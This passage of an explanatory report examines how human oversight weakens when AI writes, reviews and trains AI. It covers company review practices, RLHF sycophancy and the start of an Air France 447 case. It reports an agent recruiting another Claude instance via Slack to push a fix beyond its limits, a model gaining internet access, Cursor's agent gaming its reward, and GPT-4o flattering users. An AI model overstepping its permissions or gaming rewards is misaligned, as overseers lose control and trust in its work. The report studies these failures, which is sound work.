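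Osmani's proposal requires people to know which changes need a careful look, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know this. Only 14% reported clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and reinstates human review for engineers who have been releasing risky changes without asking for it. Most employers couldn't copy this scheme yet, because only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach users.

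## Records from companies that use AI to build AI

At an AI company, a coding agent may be writing the code that trains the next model, or the tests used to decide whether that model is safe to release. Its mistakes can therefore affect later models, whereas the damage from a coding agent's mistake in an online shop mostly stays in the shop. For example, the agent might write a faulty test that gives full marks to answers with invented sources. If the company trains a model against that test, the model will invent sources more often and score higher. This is link 4 of the loop, in which weak oversight shapes later systems. This link could operate most directly at AI companies, because the systems people supervise there help make their successors and the tools for checking them.

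In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors. Clark added in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that organisations need tools to verify that AI systems' work is correct and fits human intentions.

Company records like these show how much work people have handed over to AI. Direct evidence for link 4 would be a fault in a released model traced back to a change that nobody reviewed, and these records contain no such case. The companies also sell the systems in question and choose what to publish.

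### More code than people can read

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is probably an underestimate, since Anthropic can't attribute every line, and some of the rest is code that other software generated. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

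The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's best model let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

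The quantity of code matters for oversight even if some of it adds little value, because reviewers have to read that part too. If engineers used to spend 10% of their week reading colleagues' changes, and everyone now merges eight times as much code, reading it with the same care would take 80% of the week.

The number of separate changes has grown even faster. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure may be a peak rather than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day early that month and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. If a person spent five minutes on each change, 2,500 changes would occupy 26 people for a full working day, 17,000 would occupy 177, and 30,000 would occupy more than 300.

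The same chart shows a "quiet week" at the end of July, when merges fell from 6,000–8,000 per weekday to under 1,000. If this happened because most of the staff were away, then most changes still depended on a person to start or approve them. But Anthropic may have frozen its code for some other reason, in which case the drop would be little evidence of how much people were involved.

### What a falling correction rate measures

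Anthropic reports that over the year to mid-2026 its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days.

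This is some of the best company evidence for link 1, the claim that more capable systems need less help. But the measure can't fully separate a better agent from a less attentive user. Another Claude model counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. An engineer who stops checking the agent's work also stops correcting it, and if the judge overlooks the same defect, the session counts as a success. A measure based on the programmers' reactions in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would have counted every silent defect they missed as good work.

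Inattention is unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points in six months, and some of Claude's results can be measured without anyone reading the code. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fall in errors shows that the fixes worked, though it doesn't rule out new problems elsewhere. Anthropic could find out how much of the improvement is real by having experts examine a random sample of the sessions that nobody corrected.

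### The automated reviewer

Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it merges. The company tested this automated review on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so the reviewer adds something to human review. The retrospective test doesn't show how well it would replace human review, because it covers only bugs that caused incidents. Suppose people catch 80 of every 100 bugs. If the reviewer catches a third of the 20 they miss, about 13 still reach users. If it replaced people and caught a third of all bugs, about 67 would reach users. It may do better than that on ordinary bugs, since the ones behind incidents were presumably hard to spot.

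The test may also be flawed. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's review agents can look up past incidents. That makes sense in daily use, but an agent that could look up an incident while being tested on it would have an unfair advantage. Anthropic doesn't report whether it prevented this.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also reports that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This could mean that automated review finds more faults or that the changes contain more faults. The company became more confident in the agents' findings after it required them to write a proof of each one.

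### Which changes still need a person

Anthropic reviews code differently in its main codebase and in Claude Code, which has its own repositories. In the main codebase, according to Clinton, the company sorts code by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, AI reviewers can approve changes, and people check a sample of those approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer can only post comments for people to approve until staff trust it, and staff test it by trying to sneak malicious changes past it.

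Clinton doesn't say which codebases still require human approval, so outsiders can't tell whether they include the code that trains and tests models. Whether they do matters more for link 4 than anything else in his account.

The rules for Claude Code are more specific. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that an automated classifier estimates how risky a change is, which determines whether it needs approval from no one, one person or two. Wang wrote the post with Morgan Westlee Lunt and Addy Osmani, who has stopped recommending that people read every line. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the process, lists the files for billing, the program that updates users' copies, and automated testing controls. An agent's approval does not count as a person's approval.

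The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. Where the goal is met, people read a colleague's change only if it is risky. Anthropic also sells a tiered scheme to customers, and Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes some of its settings that let a bot's change merge before any person has looked at it.

The classifier and the fixed list of files fail differently. If the classifier mistakes a dangerous change for a routine one, no person reviews it. The fixed list can't make that mistake because it considers only which file changed, but this also means that a corrected typo in the billing code has to wait for a person, while a dangerous change to an unlisted file may not. Using both, as the Claude Code team does, covers some of the weaknesses of each.

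From June to September, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Falling revert rates are evidence that people can read less of the code without doing much harm to the product. They don't necessarily mean fewer failures, because twice as many changes at 60% of the old revert rate would produce a fifth more reverts.

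Reverts also reflect only the faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. The team can instead switch off a feature or write another fix, though it also tracks incident rates. Tracking reverts and incidents works for a product like Claude Code because users complain quickly when it breaks. But a mistake in research code may lower a model's score only slightly, or even raise it, and nobody reverts a change that seems to have helped. So the evidence from Claude Code doesn't carry over easily to the code that matters most for link 4.

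Human approval stopped one agent from bypassing its limits. Anthropic has an agent that investigates failures in the company's services and can write fixes but not deploy them. After a model upgrade, this agent used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix, though nobody had told it to. A required human review caught the attempt, and Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to cover its access to other agents. If the second agent had also been able to approve changes, the fix might have gone through because two seemingly separate systems backed it.

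### When every reviewer is Claude

Clinton argues that using several narrow review agents, each with its own focus and context, prevents them from sharing biases and blind spots. paddo objects that the agents are all Claude, so their votes aren't independent. This disagreement is about the covariance term in Ghanem's formula. A second reviewer helps much less if it fails on the same changes as the first.

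To test this, paddo looked at 51 cases in which a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them the other model found at least one real bug, and in 29 it found a serious one. One such bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. Twelve of the 29 serious cases came from a single large change, some code changed between the two reviews, and Claude decided which findings were valid. The larger problem is that paddo didn't compare the other models with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. There is a little evidence on this from a separate benchmark, where one Claude model failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time. Repeating a review with the same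 model would have been useless in that case, but one change isn't enough to show how common such cases are.

According to paddo, Anthropic's Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and changes the reviewer only if its score improves. This check doesn't depend on the reviewer's own opinion, and it should stop the reviewer from getting worse at finding known kinds of bug. It offers less protection against a new kind that every Claude model tends to miss, at least until such a bug causes an incident.

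The process also affects what people know about the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was probably true of most large programs before AI, but somebody usually understood each part, having written it, and could say whether a proposed fix made sense. If one agent wrote the part and another reviewed it, there may be no such person. Chan and colleagues include understanding in their definition of oversight, so a team could keep its power to stop a change and still lose much of its oversight.

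### From writing to reviewing to choosing goals

*When AI builds itself* reports that one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Staff increasingly start changes by describing them in Slack to an agent called Claude Tag. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that by July Claude Tag was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's product changes.

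Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it. By mid-2026, many of its staff thought Claude's code was roughly as good as human code. But people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest remaining part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up.

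The law also explains why a company would want to cut review even if nobody has become complacent. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. Halving the review time would have made the process 11% faster. If AI cuts the writing to 48 minutes, the change takes 2.8 hours in total, and halving the review time makes the process 56% faster. The errors that review catches may do as much harm as before, but waiting for review now slows the company down more.

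As AI takes over more of the reviewing, people are left to choose goals and decide which results to trust. Clinton describes this change in his department, where attention has moved from reviewing code and bug reports to watching dashboards and the automated loops that do that work. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in research taste, which includes knowing which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

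People may not be able to keep this judgement without doing the work it came from. Today's senior researchers learned to recognise dead ends by running into many of them. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's impression, but it resembles Bainbridge's account of operators who have to take over a plant they no longer run.

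### Does judgement stay human?

AI systems do best at research when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model sped the code up roughly threefold, and by April 2026 a newer one sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends on how slow the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train models 52 times faster. The comparison with a person is still fair because both start from the same code.

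An experiment from April 2026 gave agents more freedom. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is itself a question about oversight. The lowest benchmark was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the highest was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The experiment measured how much of the gap a method recovered:

share recovered = (score achieved − lower benchmark) / (upper benchmark − lower benchmark).

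Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the two benchmarks in a week, while Claude agents recovered 97%. If the benchmarks were 60% and 80% accuracy, for instance, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, while two people working ordinary weeks would have spent about 80 hours. For a company that can afford the computing power, the result matters more than this imbalance. A more serious limitation is that the agents' methods didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents were very good at improving a score that imperfectly measured what the company wanted.

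Agents have since done well on a wider set of safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is evidence against the simple version of link 4, in which delegating research makes later models worse. But the researchers could measure all ten faults, and an agent can't be rewarded for reducing a fault that nobody has learned to measure.

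Anthropic has tried to test judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It then showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

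The researchers had gone wrong at these moments, so their next steps were easier to improve on than usual. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the April model scored 64% on the first kind of moment and 20% on the second, researchers would have to be going wrong more than two thirds of the time for it to beat them overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still informative because both models were tested on the same moments.

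*TASTE* (2026) contains the most discouraging result for AI judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. If each model judged each pair once, a single model that guessed would score that well about 4% of the time, but the best of ten guessing models would do so about a third of the time. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's flagship scored below it.

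Together, these studies suggest that the important distinction is whether work can be scored reliably. Agents beat people at improving a measurable result, but can't yet reliably tell which safety research is worth doing. People therefore still have to make that judgment, though the human estimate of 77% means that they often disagree with the experts too.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up AI progress even without research taste, because most of that progress is incremental. A safety team might then face the worst combination for link 4, in which agents rapidly improve whatever they can measure and a few people have to notice what the measures leave out. Anthropic also suggests that models may eventually acquire taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. TASTE has shown no such improvement so far, but it is one small test, and its two rounds were only three months apart.

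### OpenAI's changes in autumn 2026

Weak oversight does not always lead to weaker oversight, because an AI company that discovers a failure may pause its work. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. Staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough. Each model must also pass a review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

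The review before staff use matters particularly for the feedback loop. If a company reviewed models only before public release, a faulty model might already have spent months writing the company's code and helping to train the next model. An earlier review can catch the problem before the model helps build its successor. How much the review catches depends on the quality of the safety case, and OpenAI's agents may well do some of the work that goes into that too.

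OpenAI can also halt jobs centrally, stopping a job's model output within 35 seconds of the order. That is very fast compared with a training run that lasts weeks, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a file in one second. Someone must also notice a problem before giving the order. The ability to halt jobs therefore gives overseers causal power but not epistemic access, two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. An outside audit had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The company now monitors all trial-and-error training and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

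These measures are a second example, after OpenAI's July shutdown, of link 4 running in reverse. They also show that a leading company will accept a delay of more than a week despite competition, but not that it will do so when it would lose more or the danger is less visible. Anthropic favours having the option of a wider slowdown, but argues in its essay that a pause by one company accomplishes much less, mainly changing who is in front. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. OpenAI paused only to repair its own controls, which can benefit a company even if its rivals continue. OpenAI knew about the failures it was responding to, but the loop is most dangerous where the loss of oversight keeps a company from discovering such failures.

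### Tracking the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some measure its extent, such as the number of researchers or the share of research spending that goes to computing power. Others measure the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. When the paper appeared in March 2026, companies were already publishing tests of what models can do and how they misbehave, and Anthropic had released a staff survey. Records since then contain some of the data needed for several other metrics.

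| Metric | What a company would record | Nearest public record |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its controls catch an AI system told to sabotage research | Outside auditors have tested OpenAI's monitoring. Clinton describes tests of Anthropic's reviewers but gives no detection rate. |
| Misalignment evaluations | How prone its models are to deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | Several companies publish results when they release a model. |
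| High-stakes decisions | What part AI played in decisions such as starting a large training run, and who oversaw it | No company appears to publish this. |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend reviewing AI output | No company appears to publish this. |
| Oversight retrospectives | How much AI output proves defective, broken down by how closely people reviewed it | The Claude Code team reports its change in reverts, without that breakdown. |
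| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems really try to get round controls, and how seriously | Companies describe individual cases, such as the Slack request, but publish no regular count. |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do, and how much human approval each action needs | Anthropic describes its approval tiers but gives no full list. |

Companies mostly publish information that is unlikely to harm them. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of capability tests and staff surveys as low, because good results attract customers and recruits. They rate high-stakes decisions as high, and retrospectives and subversion incidents as moderate to high because these could expose poor oversight. Data on how researchers spend their time is an exception, because it isn't especially sensitive for the company, but collecting it requires software that watches what employees do on their screens,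 and employees may object.

Among the 14 metrics, the retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap. But a simple comparison between changes that people reviewed and changes they didn't could mislead. Companies send their riskiest changes to people, so the reviewed changes might have more defects even if review works well.

Anthropic could get a better answer by having experts closely read a random sample of the changes that no person would normally see. At 15 minutes each, 200 changes a day would occupy about six people. The company already has people check a sample of automated approvals, so it may know how often they disagree with the AI reviewer. Outsiders would learn more from that rate, corrected for the sample's extra weight on risky changes, than from the share of code Claude writes. The rate would still leave out defects that the experts overlook, so the company would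 need to plant known defects to estimate how many they miss.

Governments may have to ask for the sensitive figures. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting of subversion incidents and of AI's role in high-stakes decisions, possibly as totals for the whole industry. They recommend independent checks because companies may try to avoid regulation by understating how much they have automated.

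Even accurate metrics could give a late warning, because most record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues point out that one human task, such as setting the direction of research, could still limit its pace when almost everything else is automated. If AI then took over that task, progress could accelerate sharply while the measured share of automated work rose by only a few percentage points.

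## Training experiments in which human approval is the signal

If a developer trains the next version of an agent on work that people approved, a careless approval affects that version as well as the task under review. This would be a more direct form of link 4 than a mistake in training code that nobody read, because the model would be learning from the weakened oversight itself.

### How a preference becomes a habit

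Chatbots and agents owe part of their behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, so that P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).
3. The developer trains the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

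The reward model scores answers in place of people, who couldn't score every answer that training produces. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time judge it correct, and what the reward model predicts. Training directly raises only the reward model's score, so it makes answers more correct only to the extent that the score tracks correctness.

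Training can also magnify a bias in people's choices, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the answer's reward score and β is how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and otherwise corrects it, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 70% of comparisons. The reward model then scores the agreeing answer about 0.85 higher. With β = 1 the trained model agrees 70% of the time, and with β = 3 it agrees 93% of the time. If people had preferred the correction, the same process would have made the model more truthful.

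### Work that is easy to approve

Mitchell and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents. A tired overseer may approve a plan quickly if its explanation is fluent. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output invites even less scrutiny, so later approvals are weaker evidence that the work is correct. This can happen without any developer intending it, because approval is easy to record but differs from correctness.

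A small example shows the problem. Let e be the share of an agent's tasks that contain an error and d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If she never rejects correct work, she approves 1 − e × d of the tasks. Suppose training can turn the original agent into either A or B:

| | Tasks with an error | Errors caught | Approval rate | Tasks approved despite an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
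| Original agent | 20% | 80% | 84% | 4% |
| Agent A | 10% | 80% | 92% | 2% |
| Agent B | 20% | 40% | 92% | 12% |

Agent A makes half as many errors as the original agent, while agent B makes just as many as the original but hides them better. Both reach a 92% approval rate, so training on approval rewards them equally, although six times as many errors get past the reviewer with B as with A. The approval rate would also rise to 92% if the agent stayed the same and the reviewer caught half as many errors. A developer who saw only that rate couldn't tell which of the three had happened.

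Whether tired reviewers favour agent B depends on how their judgement changes as well as on how many errors they miss. With an alert reviewer, either halving the errors or halving their visibility adds 8 percentage points to the original agent's approval rate. With a reviewer who catches half as many errors, either change adds 4 points, so the training signal is weaker but still rewards both equally. Training starts to favour hiding errors if tired reviewers judge by something the agent can easily change, such as the tone of its summary, because hiding errors then becomes easier than avoiding them.

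Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and parts of it have some support. For example, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The existing experiments each test only part of the loop, and no controlled test of the whole loop in a deployed agent appears to have been published. A developer could run one by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with approvals from fresh reviewers and the other with approvals from reviewers late in a long shift. Experts would then count the errors in each copy's work.

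### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In the best-known of these experiments, Wen and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about a long story and to write short programs. They asked people to judge the models' output from before and after training. The 35 judges of the story answers had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each program. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements.

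Training raised the share of answers that people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the story questions, when the reward model was built for that task, and from 30% to 48% on the programs. The trained model defended wrong answers about the stories with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that the judges wrote.

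The judges weren't careless. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The experiment therefore addresses only half of the loop, whether training for approval can make work harder to judge, and not whether careless judging starts the process.

Its results on the story questions are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could usually identify the right answer, so training could reward little besides sounding convincing.

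When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score and the true score now rose together. They mainly attribute the earlier divergence to the missing text. But when they gave the newer model the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

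Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human judging. The programming result still holds, but it is weaker than it looked, because the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

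The reward model's flaw is that it never sees the story, much like a reviewer who reads an agent's summary but never opens the code. If the comparison holds, training on approval is most dangerous where the people who approve can no longer see what makes the work right or wrong.

### Flattery and the people who like it

Researchers have studied approval most thoroughly in chatbots, where it can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two randomised experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a conflict and an AI system's response to it, and in the other, they discussed a conflict from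 their own lives with a chatbot.

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. But flattery also made them more certain they were right, by 25% in the live conversations, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the responses that did more to distort people's judgement.

Reward models only sometimes prefer responses that agree with a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the wrong answer increased on those prompts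 and decreased on the others. So human feedback favoured the truth on most prompts, and the outcome of training depends on which prompts a developer uses.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. That would be a problem for training agents on human approval, because the user who sets the task usually also approves the result.

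In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

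In a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The classifier mostly measured risk, so this doesn't prove that the users had lost independent judgement. In a smaller group of conversations with signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. Users who had acted against their values, for instance by sending messages that the AI system wrote for them, gave lower ratings than average, and many expressed regret. Users may therefore rate harmful conversations highly when they don't notice the harm, though they can give lower ratings when they do.

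Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit responses that take over users' judgement. Choosing the responses that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest didn't clearly raise or lower the rate of such responses. Raw thumbs-up ratings might have raised it, so how developers turn approval into a reward seems to matter a great deal.

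### Training on live users

The approvals in Mitchell and colleagues' argument come from users who click a button and move on, rather than from paid raters who follow written guidelines. The most relevant experiments are therefore those in which companies trained on their own users' reactions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would get a heart emoji. They then trained versions of the chatbot with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to each version.

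| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Small | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Larger | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned this correlation and began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward was at fault even though users had reacted sensibly in giving hearts to farewells. Hearts increased by only about 28 per 100,000 messages, and the helpfulness score came from another reward model, not from measured benefits to users.

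OpenAI discovered a similar problem only after release. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

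Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users liked it, and OpenAI released it. User approval had shaped the model in training and then helped persuade the company that the model was fine. A test that relies on the same signal as the training is unlikely to reveal a problem with that signal.

This is a better documented case of link 4 than anything in companies' records of AI-written code, because it connects a fault in a released model to the feedback that probably contributed to it. The link was not completed, however, because OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it. OpenAI now treats such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But millions of people could see the flattery, and they wouldn't see a subtle decline in the correctness of an agent's code.

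The closest thing to a test in a deployed agent comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

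Composer also learned to avoid disapproval without doing better work. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In another case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

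Some of this selectiveness is welcome. When Cursor trained its code-completion model on users' responses, the new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the two versions had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to get away with, since people trying to get work done will complain. That is persuasive for faults that users run into, but a flawed edit also stays in the code when nobody notices the flaw, as happened with most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Cursor doesn't report how careful its users were or how many errors they missed, so its experience supports the claim that agents learn to avoid disapproval but not the claim that tired users make agents worse.

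### Taking people out of the reward

One way to address these problems is to stop relying on people for the reward. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare answers according to written principles, then trained a reward model on its choices. People wrote the principles and still compared answers for helpfulness, but no longer judged which answers were harmless. For some tasks, developers can also replace the judge with a program, such as unit tests for code or a proof checker for proofs.

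People still play some part in the process. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still played a central role, alongside training data that developers generate from written specifications or constitutions. OpenAI said in 2025 that it combined rewards for being correct, helpful and safe with rewards for following its written specification and for pleasing users. Coding agents learn mainly in simulated coding environments, according to Jackson and colleagues, though Cursor also uses feedback from users.

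The case for replacing human approval with automated feedback is strong where a program can check the whole task, because fatigue and flattery don't affect its verdicts. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Shapira and colleagues also see their results as support for feedback that doesn't come from people.

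But replacing human raters helps only if the replacement examines the work more thoroughly. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated their judges by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of about 34 on average. The model that produced misleading code had therefore learned from an automatic check as superficial as a hurried person's. An AI judge trained on people's preferences may also favor responses that agree with the user, as people do.

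Mitchell and colleagues object that moving to AI feedback makes human feedback less likely to correct a system's faults. If the developer has chosen the wrong goal, a program will reward the model for pursuing it, and the score will rise. Jackson and colleagues concede that in simulated training nothing beyond the benchmark exposes a model that cheats. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and try tricks to get a better reward.

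The objection assumes that human raters notice wrong goals, but they have a poor record of doing so. Meta's users kept giving hearts while the chatbot said needless goodbyes, and researchers recognised the problem when they read its responses. Expert testers raised the warning at OpenAI, and Cursor found its problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code. In each case, the people who caught the fault were not the ones whose feedback was used as the reward. A company could therefore replace many of its raters without losing much oversight, provided that people still examined what the model did.

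Training on human comparisons requires someone to look at the answers, but training against a program can finish without anyone having read one. Reading a sample would restore some human review. If a fault appears in 1% of responses, a person who reads 200 at random has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one response in 10,000, the chance is 2%, and the reader still has to recognise the fault.

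## Accident reports and the record of driverless taxis

After a fatal accident, official investigators often reconstruct, second by second, what the person overseeing the machine saw, knew and did. Their reports show how oversight fails under real stakes, which experiments on reviewers can't reproduce. The reports are mainly evidence about link 3 of the loop, the decline of the overseer.

### Air France 447

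On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, traces the crash to a brief fault, probably caused by ice crystals blocking the probes that measure airspeed. When the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting.

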